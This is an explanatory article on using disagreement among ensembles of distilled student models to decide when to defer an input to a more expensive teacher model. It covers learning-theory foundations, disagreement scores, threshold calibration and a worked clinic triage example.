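# Disagreement among ensembles of models as a signal for deferring an input

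## What is deferral, and why ask several students instead of one?

In deferral on disagreement, several machine-learning models that take little compute to run answer the same input. If their answers match, the system uses that answer; otherwise, it sends the input to a model that takes more compute. The idea is that models which learned the same task in slightly different ways will tend to disagree on inputs where they learned it badly, so disagreement is a sign that an input warrants the extra compute.

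Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 patient messages a day and must label each one "routine" or "urgent". It has a large language model that does this well but takes minutes per message, because it reads the patient's record, writes several assessments and compares them before choosing a label. So the clinic's engineers use the model to label an archive of old messages, then train a small, fast model to reproduce those labels. The large model is called the teacher, the small one is called a student, and training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation. For each new message, the clinic can use the student's label or defer, which means passing the message to the teacher and using the teacher's label instead. The deferral rate is the share of messages the clinic defers.

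Models that can decline to answer are older than distillation. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces them to work from 1970 on the trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and the share of inputs it rejects. In the simplest version, each rejection carries a fixed penalty *c*, and the classifier should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with a decision-maker who answers whatever the model passes on, and trained the model to improve the accuracy of the two together. The decision-maker in this literature is typically a human expert who can be wrong, so *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) treats the expert's answer and the true label as separate quantities. A teacher model can fill the same role, and it can also be wrong.

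Distillation is also part of iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, gives them to several copies of the current model, and builds an answer from the replies. Because it uses many calls to the model and more time, this combination can answer better than the model alone. In the distillation step, engineers train the model to predict the combination's answer directly, and the improved model supplies the copies for the next round. The paper tests this on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned the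 tasks at worst modestly slower than it did from the correct answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) adds that the person need not take part every time, since the model can stand in more often when it is confident and less often when it is uncertain. This is a deferral rule, and it requires a way to tell when the model is uncertain.

### Why the student falls short

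Hubinger points out that a student could copy the teacher perfectly on every possible input only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. Real students have much less, and their errors are not spread evenly across inputs. Christiano and colleagues note that the mix of training questions determines how a model allocates its capacity. If most of the clinic's archive consists of repeat prescriptions and appointment changes, a small student will probably handle those well and have little capacity left for the occasional message about two drugs that interact.

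Better teachers do not remove the problem. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) distilled language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found that the student's predictions were further from the teacher's when the teacher was better. Past some point, a stronger teacher produced a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) had reported a similar result for image classifiers, where the largest teacher produced the student that matched its teacher least and had the lowest accuracy.

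Size only partly explains the mismatch, though. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that students with enough capacity to match their teachers exactly still did not. On handwritten digits, a student of the same design as its teacher agreed with it on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a network distilled from five others of the same design agreed with them on 86% at best. A smaller network trained to copy another of the same design agreed with it on only about 79% of the training images, and on 83% after more than sixteen times as much training. A matching solution existed, since the teacher's own weights were one, but training did not find it unless the student started close to those weights.

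The evidence on the capacity gap is more mixed for language models that reason in steps. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) found the gap on some tasks but not on others. When two teachers differed a lot in ability, the stronger one's students were at least as good as the weaker one's. On mathematics benchmarks, distillation usually made the student worse.

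A student can differ from its teacher and still be right. In some of the experiments by Stanton and colleagues, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which could not have happened if it had copied the teacher perfectly. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) also argues that a student can come closer to its teacher without coming closer to the right answer. The clinic needs to find the messages on which the student is wrong.

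### One student's confidence, and a second opinion

The most obvious signal for deferral is the student's own confidence. A classifier gives each label a probability, and the clinic could defer whenever the highest probability falls below a threshold. This requires no retraining, and *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) reports that it often does as well as more elaborate schemes. Running several students is worthwhile only if it works better than this.

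Many deployed language models return only text, however, so a developer who wants a confidence has to ask the model to state one. Small models do this badly. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on questions built around common misconceptions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets, regardless of its accuracy. The usefulness of stated confidence is often measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5. Models below 2 billion parameters scored close to that, and the largest scored only 0.63 to 0.66. One 12-billion-parameter model got 89% of the science questions right but had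 an AUROC of 0.51, so its confidence barely helped identify its wrong answers.

Rescaling the confidence scores does not solve this problem. An engineer can learn from past data that "95% sure" means right 70% of the time and relabel it, but Shen proves that any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores leaves the same answers at the bottom of the list. Rescaling therefore makes it easier to choose a threshold but doesn't help find the errors.

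Distillation can pass a model's overconfidence on to a student, depending on what the student is trained on. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared students that learned their confidence from different sources. On the tenth of questions that a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) rated least likely to be answered correctly, the original model was right 14% of the time, but its stated confidence was 68%. Stated confidence was 76% for a student trained on the original model's stated confidence and 30% for a student trained on the probe's estimates, which is still too high but far closer.

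There is also some evidence that models are poor judges of their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in answers presented as their own with their confidence in answers presented as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the answers were presented as the user's, but up to 60% when they were presented as the model's own.

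Comparing several answers removes the need to ask a model for its confidence. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple makes available to app developers on its devices. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100, with an AUROC of 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. They then drew five answers to the same question and checked whether these were consistent. The consistency check had an AUROC of 0.75 on open-ended trivia, against 0.53 for stated confidence, and 0.79 against 0.52 on school mathematics. Response length also did fairly well on the mathematics, at 0.68, but was useless on the trivia. When they withheld the answer wherever samples disagreed, accuracy on the questions the model still answered rose from 43% to 83%. This required several calls per question and left a share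 of the questions unanswered.

Those samples all came from one model, so they show only where that model's answers vary. If training has left the model with a firm wrong rule, five samples will mostly follow it. A second student, trained separately, may have learned a different rule. This is the reason to use an ensemble, a set of separately trained models that answer the same input.

Suppose the clinic trains three students, and a patient writes: "My gums have been bleeding since I started the new tablets. Can I move Thursday's appointment?" One student gives heavy weight to words about appointments and outputs "routine". The other two give more weight to bleeding and output "urgent". Even if each student has high confidence in its label, the clinic can tell from their disagreement that training has not settled how to label such a message, so it defers the message.

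The engineers can make the students differ in several ways:

- The random seed sets a student's starting weights and the order in which it meets the training messages. Changing it takes no design work at all.
- The training sample can vary, with each student learning from its own random draw of the archive.
- The architecture, meaning the design and size of the network, can differ from student to student.
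- The base model, the general-purpose model from which a student's training starts, can come from another developer, with another history of training data behind it.

The students all learn from the same teacher's labels, so none of these changes protects them from a mistake in the labels. Sometimes the students share a mistake for other reasons. Another patient writes that she feels much better, that the chest pain went away overnight and only her arm is still numb. All three students have learned that "much better" goes with routine messages, so all three output "routine". This is an agreed error, meaning an input on which the members are wrong but agree closely enough to avoid deferral.

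### Counting the system's errors

Whoever answers, the system can fail in two ways. Mozannar and Sontag build their account of deferral on this sum, which for an ensemble and a teacher reads:

system error = P(no deferral and wrong) + P(deferral and teacher wrong)

In the clinic, with its three students and its 1,000 messages, a day might go like this.

| What happens | Messages | Errors |
|---|---|---|
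| Students agree and are right | 800 | 0 |
| Students agree and are wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Students disagree, teacher answers | 180 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 29 |

The system error is 0.020 + 0.009, or 2.9%, at a deferral rate of 18%. If a call to the teacher costs a hundred times as much as a call to a student, the day's calls cost about a fifth as much as sending everything to the teacher.

The teacher's 9 errors are among the 180 messages that the clinic already knows are doubtful, so a nurse could read through those. The other 20 errors are among the 820 messages on which the students agreed, and the rule gave no warning of them. A flawless teacher would remove the 9 errors but not the 20. The sum also counts every error equally, which a clinic probably wouldn't do, since calling a heart attack routine is much worse than calling a repeat prescription urgent. The general form of the sum in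 Mozannar and Sontag allows each error to be weighted differently.

They also derive the ideal rule for when all errors are equally bad, which is to defer exactly when the classifier's chance of being right is no higher than the expert's. Disagreement among the students serves as a proxy for how likely the classifier is to be right, but it carries no direct information about the teacher. If a message is too vague for any system to sort, the students may disagree and the teacher may do no better than they did.

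The table doesn't show how the students would have done on the 180 messages they passed to the teacher. If their majority vote would have been wrong on 60 of them, the students alone would make 80 errors a day, and the 180 calls to the teacher reduce that to 29. If the vote would have been wrong on only 10, the students alone would make 30 errors, and the same 180 calls prevent only one. Both cases produce the same table and the same 2.9% error rate. The method's value therefore depends on how many of the students' errors occur on messages where they disagree, and how many occur where they agree and so never reach the teacher.

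## Why should disagreement mark inputs that the training data left open?

Training data eliminate some rules for labelling inputs but are consistent with others. If the remaining rules give a new input different labels, the data have not settled its label, and models that learned conflicting rules will disagree on it. In the 1990s, learning theorists worked this idea out on problems simple enough to solve exactly. These problems show when a model's errors must fall on inputs where the consistent rules disagree, and how an error can fall elsewhere.

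### Thresholds on a line

Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and each possible rule labels numbers at or above some threshold positive and numbers below it negative. In the training data, the highest negative example is 0.4 and the lowest positive example is 0.6, so every threshold above 0.4 and up to 0.6 fits the data. In learning theory, the version space is the set of all rules in a model class that fit the training data. Here it consists of the rules with those thresholds.

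All of these thresholds label 0.3 negative and 0.8 positive. If the true rule is a threshold, it also fits the data, so it is in the version space. Any answer on which the whole version space agrees is therefore correct. Two thresholds that fit the data can differ only between 0.4 and 0.6, so a student that fits the data can make errors only there.

An ensemble contains only a few rules from the version space, so its members will all agree on some of the open inputs. A tenth of the consistent thresholds lie below 0.42 and label the input 0.42 positive. Two students with randomly chosen consistent thresholds therefore disagree on 0.42 with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. They disagree on 0.5 half the time. The table below averages over inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the true threshold equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The system defers whenever the students disagree.

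| Students | Deferral rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Every consistent rule | 20.0% | 0% |

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) point out in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* that if the truth is itself a random pick from the version space, comparing a student with the truth is the same as comparing it with another student. The rate at which two students disagree therefore equals one student's error rate, which is why both are 6.7%, and an engineer can estimate the error rate without knowing the correct labels. But the errors and the disagreements need not fall on the same inputs. With two students, the second shares half of the first one's errors, and the two agree on those inputs.

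Disagreement marks the open inputs only if the students' thresholds are spread out. If the training method always put the threshold halfway between the nearest examples, ten students would all learn 0.5 and never disagree, even though the data left a fifth of the inputs open. Two students with thresholds at opposite ends of the gap would disagree on every open input.

### A truth outside the class

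Now suppose the true rule is "positive only from 0.6 to 0.9", and the training data contain nothing above 0.9. The examples look the same as before, so the version space is the same. Every threshold in it labels 0.95 positive, but the right label is negative. Adding students or more training data from below 0.9 would not help, because every threshold that fits the data would still give the wrong label.

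Something similar could happen at the clinic. Suppose every temperature in its archive is in Celsius, and every student has learned that a higher reading is more urgent. A patient who uses Fahrenheit reports a normal 98.6. All three students output "urgent", so the message never reaches the teacher.

The assumption that failed is realizability, which means that the model class contains the correct rule. When every rule in the version space gives the same answer, no rule in the class both fits the data and gives a different answer. This proves that the answer is right only if realizability holds.

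An engineer could respond by widening the class, for instance to intervals with both a lower and an upper end. If the highest positive example is 0.88, a consistent interval can end anywhere from 0.88 to 1, so the rules now disagree on every input above 0.88, including 0.95. A system that defers on any disagreement in the version space now defers 32% of inputs instead of 20%, even if the true rule is a plain threshold. If the class contained every possible labelling, the rules would disagree on every unseen input, and the system would defer them all. Agreement is informative only because the class excludes some rules, and the true rule could be one of them.

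Realizability is a doubtful assumption for distilled students, because a small student may be unable to represent its teacher's rule. The "true rule" in these arguments is the teacher's rule, so even a perfect guarantee would ensure only that the students match the teacher.

### Query by committee

Researchers used disagreement to reduce the number of labels they needed before anyone applied these ideas to distilled models. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) proposed training an even number of students on the same data, each drawn at random from the version space, then finding an input that half of them label positive and half negative. The teacher labels that input, and the students train again. With very many students, each label obtained this way halves the version space, just as guessing the middle number halves the remaining range in a game where the only replies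 are "higher" and "lower".

Freund and colleagues analysed a version with two students and a stream of unlabelled inputs. For each input, the procedure picks two rules at random from the version space. If they agree on the label, it discards the input. Otherwise, it requests the true label and removes every rule that got it wrong.

Query by committee mostly requests labels that will eliminate many rules whichever way they turn out. If a share *F* of the version space labels an input positive, two random rules differ on that input with probability 2*F*(1 − *F*), so the procedure requests a label about 2% of the time when only 1% of the rules dissent, and half the time when the rules are evenly split. In the threshold problem, each request removes 40% of the remaining gap on average, and ten requests shrink the gap from 0.2 to an average of about 0.001. Labels for randomly chosen inputs are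 much less useful, because four in five would initially fall outside the gap, where the answer is already certain, and that proportion rises as the gap narrows. Halving the error takes about twice as many random labels, but only a roughly constant number of extra labels with query by committee.

Splitting the version space evenly is not enough by itself. Freund and colleagues describe a case with two equally common kinds of input, each with its own unknown threshold. A learner that requested labels only for the first kind could halve the version space every time and learn nothing about the second. Query by committee avoids this because it draws its candidates from the ordinary stream of inputs. Once the first threshold is nearly settled, few inputs of that kind cause disagreement, so most requests concern the second.

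Their theorem has four conditions:

- The class contains the true rule, and every label is correct.
- The true rule is a random draw from a known probability distribution over the class, called the prior. The students are random draws from the same prior, restricted to the version space.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. For thresholds this is 1.
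- The expected information from the next request always stays above some fixed positive amount, whatever labels came before.

When these conditions hold, the final error is very likely to be below a chosen target ε. The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, although the number of unlabelled inputs needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. The condition on information is the hardest to establish. Freund and colleagues proved it for perceptrons, which are simple linear classifiers, when the inputs and the prior are close to uniform and the learner has first seen some ordinary labelled examples.

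The procedure stops once the students have agreed on enough inputs in a row. If it has made ten requests so far, it stops after about 900 consecutive agreements for a target error of 1% and an allowed 5% chance of missing that target. This supports trusting students that agree, but only if the truth is drawn from the same pool as the students. In the example with no data above 0.9, the students would agree on every input from that region and be wrong each time.

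The prior does not have to be exact. If the assumed prior never understates the probability of a set of rules by more than a factor of λ, the procedure may need about λ² times as many unlabelled inputs, but only slightly more labels. If the assumed prior gives the truth no probability, no finite λ is large enough.

Picking a random rule from the version space also takes a lot of computation for most model classes. Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby reduced the computation in *Query By Committee Made Real* by projecting the problem onto fewer dimensions. With neural networks, engineers usually train several from different random seeds instead, an approach known as deep ensembles. These networks are not guaranteed to be fair draws from the version space, so the table above probably overstates how well they work.

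### Refusing to answer

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied classifiers that may defer an input instead of answering. Their strategy answers only when all the rules in the version space, which are the rules in the classifier's class that fit the training data, agree on the input. If the class contains the true rule and the labels are correct, the strategy never gives a wrong answer.

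No other strategy with that guarantee answers more inputs. Suppose one did answer an input on which two rules that fit the training data disagree. Either rule could be the true one, so the answer would be wrong in one of the two cases. The system therefore risks an error whenever it answers an input that the data left open.

The price is in refusals. For a class of *N* rules and *m* training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

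share of inputs refused ≤ (0.69 × *N* + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

With 1,000 rules, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this guarantees that the classifier refuses at most 0.7% of inputs. With 1,000 examples, the guarantee allows it to refuse up to 70%. With the same 1,000 examples, a classifier that answers every input using any one consistent rule is guaranteed an error of at most about 1%, because its bound depends on the logarithm of *N*. Getting from 1% error to none can therefore require refusing many more inputs. The bound is a worst case, but El-Yaniv and Wiener construct problems in which refusals do grow in proportion to the number of rules.

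When there are infinitely many possible rules, the strategy can end up refusing every input. In one of El-Yaniv and Wiener's examples, the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true rule is a straight line between them. However many examples the learner has seen, some line that fits them all would mislabel the next input, because each arc bulges slightly between any two known points. The strategy therefore refuses everything, while an ordinary classifier trained on the same data would soon make few errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that under a less unfavourable arrangement, where the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the share of refusals shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

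An engineer can apply this strategy to linear classifiers without listing the rules. They add the new input to the training data with a positive label and check whether a line still separates the two classes, then do the same with a negative label. If a line separates the classes in both cases, the training data left the input open. This test finds any disagreement in the version space, whereas a handful of trained models may all happen to give the input the same label.

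El-Yaniv and Wiener assume that new inputs resemble the training data. In *Knows What It Knows* (2008), Li, Littman and Walsh drop that assumption and let an adversary choose every input. They had in mind learners whose actions affect what they see next. In their framework, a learner either gives an answer within a set tolerance of the truth or outputs "I don't know" and then sees the correct label. It may fail only with a small probability, and it may output "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

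For a finite class without noise, the learner again answers only when all the remaining rules agree. Each refusal eliminates at least one rule, so a class of *N* rules allows at most *N* − 1 refusals. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them, and the learner must predict from the group present whether a fight will break out. With 20 patrons there are about a million possible groups but only 380 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner can refuse at most 379 times, whatever order the groups arrive in.

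Other classes can require many more refusals. Suppose a message is urgent only if certain symptoms are all present, and the learner must work out which ones from a list of 40. A learner that guesses "not urgent" whenever it is unsure will make at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may need on the order of a million refusals.

Li and colleagues note that if no rules survive, the truth was outside the class. This check does little to guard against failures of realizability when there are only two labels, because the learner sees a label only after the rules have disagreed. At least one rule then predicts each label, so some rule survives whichever label is correct. In the clinic, the teacher's label on a deferred message will always match at least one student's, so these labels can never reveal a mistake that all the students share. To find one, the clinic would have to send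 the teacher some of the messages on which the students agree.

### Inductive ambiguity identification

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) treat this as a research problem for AI safety, which they call inductive ambiguity identification. The problem is to train a system to detect when its training data do not determine the answer, and to ask a person only in those cases. They want guarantees strong enough for settings where one mistake could be catastrophic, such as a guarantee that the system makes no significant mistakes after some initial period.

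Taylor and colleagues use a parable about an army's neural network that was trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learned to measure brightness. If a learner kept both tank type and brightness as possible rules, the two would conflict on a sunny photograph of an American tank, and the learner would refer the photograph to a human. But Taylor and colleagues expect ordinary training to settle on very simple boundaries such as brightness. If every student in an ensemble does so, they will all agree on the sunny American tank and be wrong. Realizability still holds, since the hypothesis class contains the right rule, but no student has learned that rule.

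Taylor and colleagues find "knows what it knows" learning appealing because its guarantee still holds when the inputs change, for instance if the Soviets start disguising their tanks. The two main obstacles they see are that efficient algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of rules, and that the guarantees need realizability. An extension that relaxes realizability can require a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules.

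Taylor makes the second objection more bluntly in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. She points out that the real universe won't be among a learner's hypotheses, because it is too large for the learner to represent. She proposes a weaker requirement, a "grain of truth": the learner's prior must give each possible rule at least 1/*k* of the probability that the true prior gives it. Freund and colleagues allowed a wrong prior under essentially the same condition, with λ in place of *k*. Later researchers used a similar assumption to build a Bayesian imitator that asks for help. With a grain of truth, the learner can be badly wrong about which rules are likely, but its prior must still include the right one.

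Taylor and colleagues also question whether ambiguity has to take the form of disagreement between rules. A system could instead use one joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions, which would represent uncertainty about an answer without a list of competing rules. They add that exact reasoning with such a distribution would be intractable.

### When labels are wrong

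So far, every label has been correct. In the threshold example, if the true threshold is 0.5 but the teacher wrongly labels 0.45 as positive, the consistent thresholds run from 0.4 to 0.45, which excludes the true one. They all classify 0.47 as positive, though its correct label is negative. Without the bad label, 0.47 would have been open, and the consistent thresholds would have disagreed on it. If the bad label had been at 0.2 instead, no threshold would fit the data, and the version space would be empty.

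A natural fix is to keep every rule whose training error is close to the lowest, and to answer only where those rules agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* drops the assumption of noise-free labels but gives a weaker guarantee. Under certain conditions, the classifier can do as well as the best rule in the class on the inputs it answers, and the share it refuses shrinks as the data grow. But finding the rule with the fewest training errors can be computationally hard. Matching the best rule also doesn't help with the input at 0.95, where the best threshold is as wrong as all the others.

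Noise also raises the number of refusals. In one example from Li and colleagues, a learner must estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. It would need only one refusal if it could see the probability directly, but because it sees only individual tosses, it needs about 740 to be 95% sure of coming within five percentage points.

Students can agree about an outcome that is still hard to predict. After enough tosses of the coin, they will all agree that the chance of heads is 50%, but none of them can predict the next toss. Similarly, more training data may lead the students to agree on the clinic's vaguest messages without making the right label any easier to know. For noisy problems, Freund and colleagues suggested using larger ensembles and a more refined definition of disagreement than whether two labels differ.

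## How is disagreement measured and turned into a rule?

To build a deferral rule, an engineer trains the students, chooses a disagreement score that measures how much their answers to an input differ, and sets a threshold at which the system defers. The simplest score is whether the students' labels match, but this ignores how confident each student is and is of little use when the answers are numbers or paragraphs.

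### Training the students

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) described the usual way to train a deep ensemble in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*:

1. Choose a training objective under which a network scores best, on average, by giving the true probabilities. Such an objective is called a proper scoring rule. The standard loss for classifiers, which penalises a low probability on the correct label, is one.
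2. Give each network its own random starting weights. The recommended default is five networks.
3. Train each network separately on the whole training set, shuffling the examples differently for each.
4. For a new input, average the networks' probabilities.

If each network learns from its own random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement, it sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse, and that random starting weights and data shuffling were enough. They cite an earlier result that bounds the error of an ensemble of decision trees using the accuracy of its members and the correlation between their predictions. Smaller samples can reduce the correlation, but they make each member less accurate.

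The recipe assumes that the networks are trained from scratch. Students that start from the same pretrained base model share most of their starting weights, so changing the seed creates less variation among them.

### Scores for labels and numbers

*Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) uses a cascade, in which models are arranged in levels from cheapest to most expensive to run. Several models vote at each level, and the input moves up a level if the leading answer's share of the votes is at or below a threshold. This works even with models that return only text, but the share can take only a few values. With three models and two labels, the leading label gets either two thirds of the votes or all of them, so the only useful rule is to defer unless the vote is unanimous. With five models, the engineer can also accept four votes out of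 five.

If the students' probabilities are available, the system can average the probability they give to the leading answer and defer when that average is low. This is the other rule that Kolawole and colleagues use. It allows finer control over the deferral rate, but it cannot distinguish disagreement among the students from doubt they all share. Suppose two of the clinic's students give the message about bleeding gums a 0.9 probability of being urgent, and the third gives it 0.1. Another patient writes, "I haven't felt quite right since Tuesday," and all three give that message a probability of 0.633. Both messages average 0.633, so the rule treats them the same way.

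Mutual information separates the two cases by comparing entropies. Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. For two labels with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

This is zero when one label is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when both are equally likely. The units are called nats. The mutual information between the label and the choice of student is then

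mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the students' predictions

| | Bleeding gums | Not quite right |
|---|---|---|
| Students' probabilities of "urgent" | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.633, 0.633, 0.633 |
| Average probability | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Share of votes for "urgent" | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.657 | 0.657 |
| Average entropy of the predictions | 0.325 | 0.657 |
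| Mutual information | 0.332 | 0 |

Mutual information is high when the students make confident but conflicting predictions, and zero when they all give the same probabilities, however uncertain. It therefore separates inputs the students disagree on, which the teacher may be able to resolve, from noisy inputs, which may have no clear answer.

The students' predictions may also all be uncertain because the students lack information that the teacher has, even if the message isn't noisy. For example, a patient may write that she hasn't felt right since Tuesday, and only the teacher has access to the record showing that she had surgery on Monday. A rule based on mutual information alone would never defer that message. The clinic could also defer whenever the average prediction is uncertain, but this would send the teacher some messages that nobody could sort.

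Mutual information also depends on how well the students' probabilities reflect their accuracy. If the three students were overconfident and gave the bleeding gums message probabilities of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.001, the score would rise from 0.33 to 0.63, although their votes would stay the same.

When the outputs are numbers, the usual score is their variance. Suppose the students predict how many hours a patient can safely wait. Predictions of 4, 5 and 30 hours have an average of 13 and a variance of about 145. Predictions of 12, 13 and 14 hours have the same average but a variance of only 0.7. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also have each network output a variance of its own, which estimates the noise in the answer. They combine the two:

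total variance = average of the networks' own variances + variance of their predictions

On a small test problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, the variance of the predictions alone was a worse measure of uncertainty than one that also included learned variances. That matters to an engineer who needs to know how far off an answer might be. For deferral, the variance of the predictions may still be more useful than the learned variances, because a teacher can correct a student's mistake but cannot remove noise from the outcome.

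### Scores for free text

If the students write replies to patients, two replies can give the same advice in different words, so a rule that requires exact matches would defer almost every input. On mathematics problems, Kolawole and colleagues avoid this by comparing only the final number. They leave open-ended writing out of their study because it has no short answer to compare.

Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, compare the meanings of full answers. Several small models each write an answer, and a similarity measure scores every pair of answers. One such measure turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how closely the lists align. Each answer's score is its average similarity to the others. If the highest score is above a threshold, the system returns that answer; otherwise,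 it defers.

Suppose three students write replies A, B and C. The similarity is 0.9 between A and B, 0.3 between A and C, and 0.4 between B and C. Reply A scores 0.60, B scores 0.65 and C scores 0.35. The clinic would send reply B to the patient if the threshold were 0.6, but would defer if it were 0.7.

The method needs no extra training and works with models that return only text. But a measure based on word overlap would rate "Take two tablets a day" and "Take ten tablets a day" as close, because they share four of their five words, even though they conflict. Soiffer and colleagues tested such measures alongside ones trained to capture meaning. Even a good measure of meaning gives only a degree of similarity, but the clinic needs to know whether the replies differ in a way that matters to the patient.

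Soiffer and colleagues report that models from different families assign systematically different probabilities to their own words, so one model can dominate an average of their confidence scores. For their confidence-based baseline, they first measured each model's typical confidence on training data, then scored each new answer by how far the model's confidence was above or below that level.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, need only one written answer. A second model reads the question and the answer, and assigns a probability to each token of the answer, given everything before it. (A token is a word or part of a word.) For an answer of *T* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₜ, the cross-model perplexity is

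perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₜ) / *T*)

The perplexity is 1 if the second model gives every token in the answer a probability of 1, and it rises as those probabilities fall. If a four-token answer gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1. If the last probability is 0.02 instead, the perplexity is about 3.0. In one of Gorbett and Jana's examples, a model gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. The second model gives that token a low probability, which marks the answer as a likely error.

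They also define cross-model entropy, which is the second model's uncertainty about the next token, averaged over the positions in the answer, regardless of which tokens the answer contains. If the second model gave "1941" nearly all the probability and the answer contained "1942", perplexity would be high but entropy low. If it spread the probability over many years, both could be high.

Perplexity can also be high for a correct answer if the second model assigns a low probability to its wording. Like the other scores, it does not detect errors caused by a gap in knowledge that both models share. Computing it also requires the second model's probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

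### Choosing the threshold

An engineer can set the threshold to fit a limit on deferrals. If the clinic can make at most 180 calls to the teacher a day, the engineer can score a batch of recent messages and choose the threshold that would defer 18% of them. This method doesn't require labeled messages, but it doesn't estimate how many of the students' answers will be wrong.

To control those errors, the clinic needs a held-out sample of labelled messages, which the students did not train on. For each possible threshold, Kolawole and colleagues count the inputs that the cheap models would both keep and get wrong, then divide by the total number of inputs in the sample. They accept a threshold if the result is below a chosen tolerance. On the clinic's day of 1,000 messages, the students agreed on 20 wrong answers, so this figure is 2%. Those errors make up 2.4% of the 820 messages that the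 students answered.

These two figures can differ greatly. If a system defers 90% of inputs, tolerating errors on 5% of all inputs would allow half of the students' answers to be wrong.

Kolawole and colleagues typically use about 100 labelled examples to estimate the threshold, because adding more changed the estimate little on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. But a stable threshold does not establish a low error rate. Even if the students answered 100 held-out messages without an error, the clinic could conclude with 95% confidence only that their true error rate was below 3%. To show with the same confidence that it was below 1%, the clinic would need 299 messages without an error.

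Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a procedure that accounts for this uncertainty. The engineer supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, a labelled sample, a target error rate and δ, the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The procedure runs a binary search over thresholds and, for each one, calculates an upper bound on the true error rate among the inputs the classifier would answer. Any score that ranks inputs can be used, including the ensemble's agreement.

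The bound is the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the errors in the sample. Suppose the clinic applies its unanimity rule to a held-out sample and finds 20 errors among 820 answered messages. If the true error rate were 3.5%, a sample this size would contain 20 or fewer errors only about 5% of the time. The clinic can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 3.5%. With ten times as many messages and the same proportion of errors, the bound would be about 2.7%.

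Searching over many thresholds loosens the bound, because each threshold tested is another chance for the sample to contain unusually few errors by luck. A binary search over 1,000 candidate thresholds takes about ten steps. If the clinic divides its 5% allowance equally among those steps, the bound for 20 errors in 820 messages rises from 3.5% to about 4.2%. The unanimity rule has no threshold to search for, so its bound doesn't need this adjustment.

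Geifman and El-Yaniv applied their method to a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. They guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, that the network's top five guesses would omit the right label for at most 2% of the images it answered. To meet this guarantee, the network had to decline about 40% of the images.

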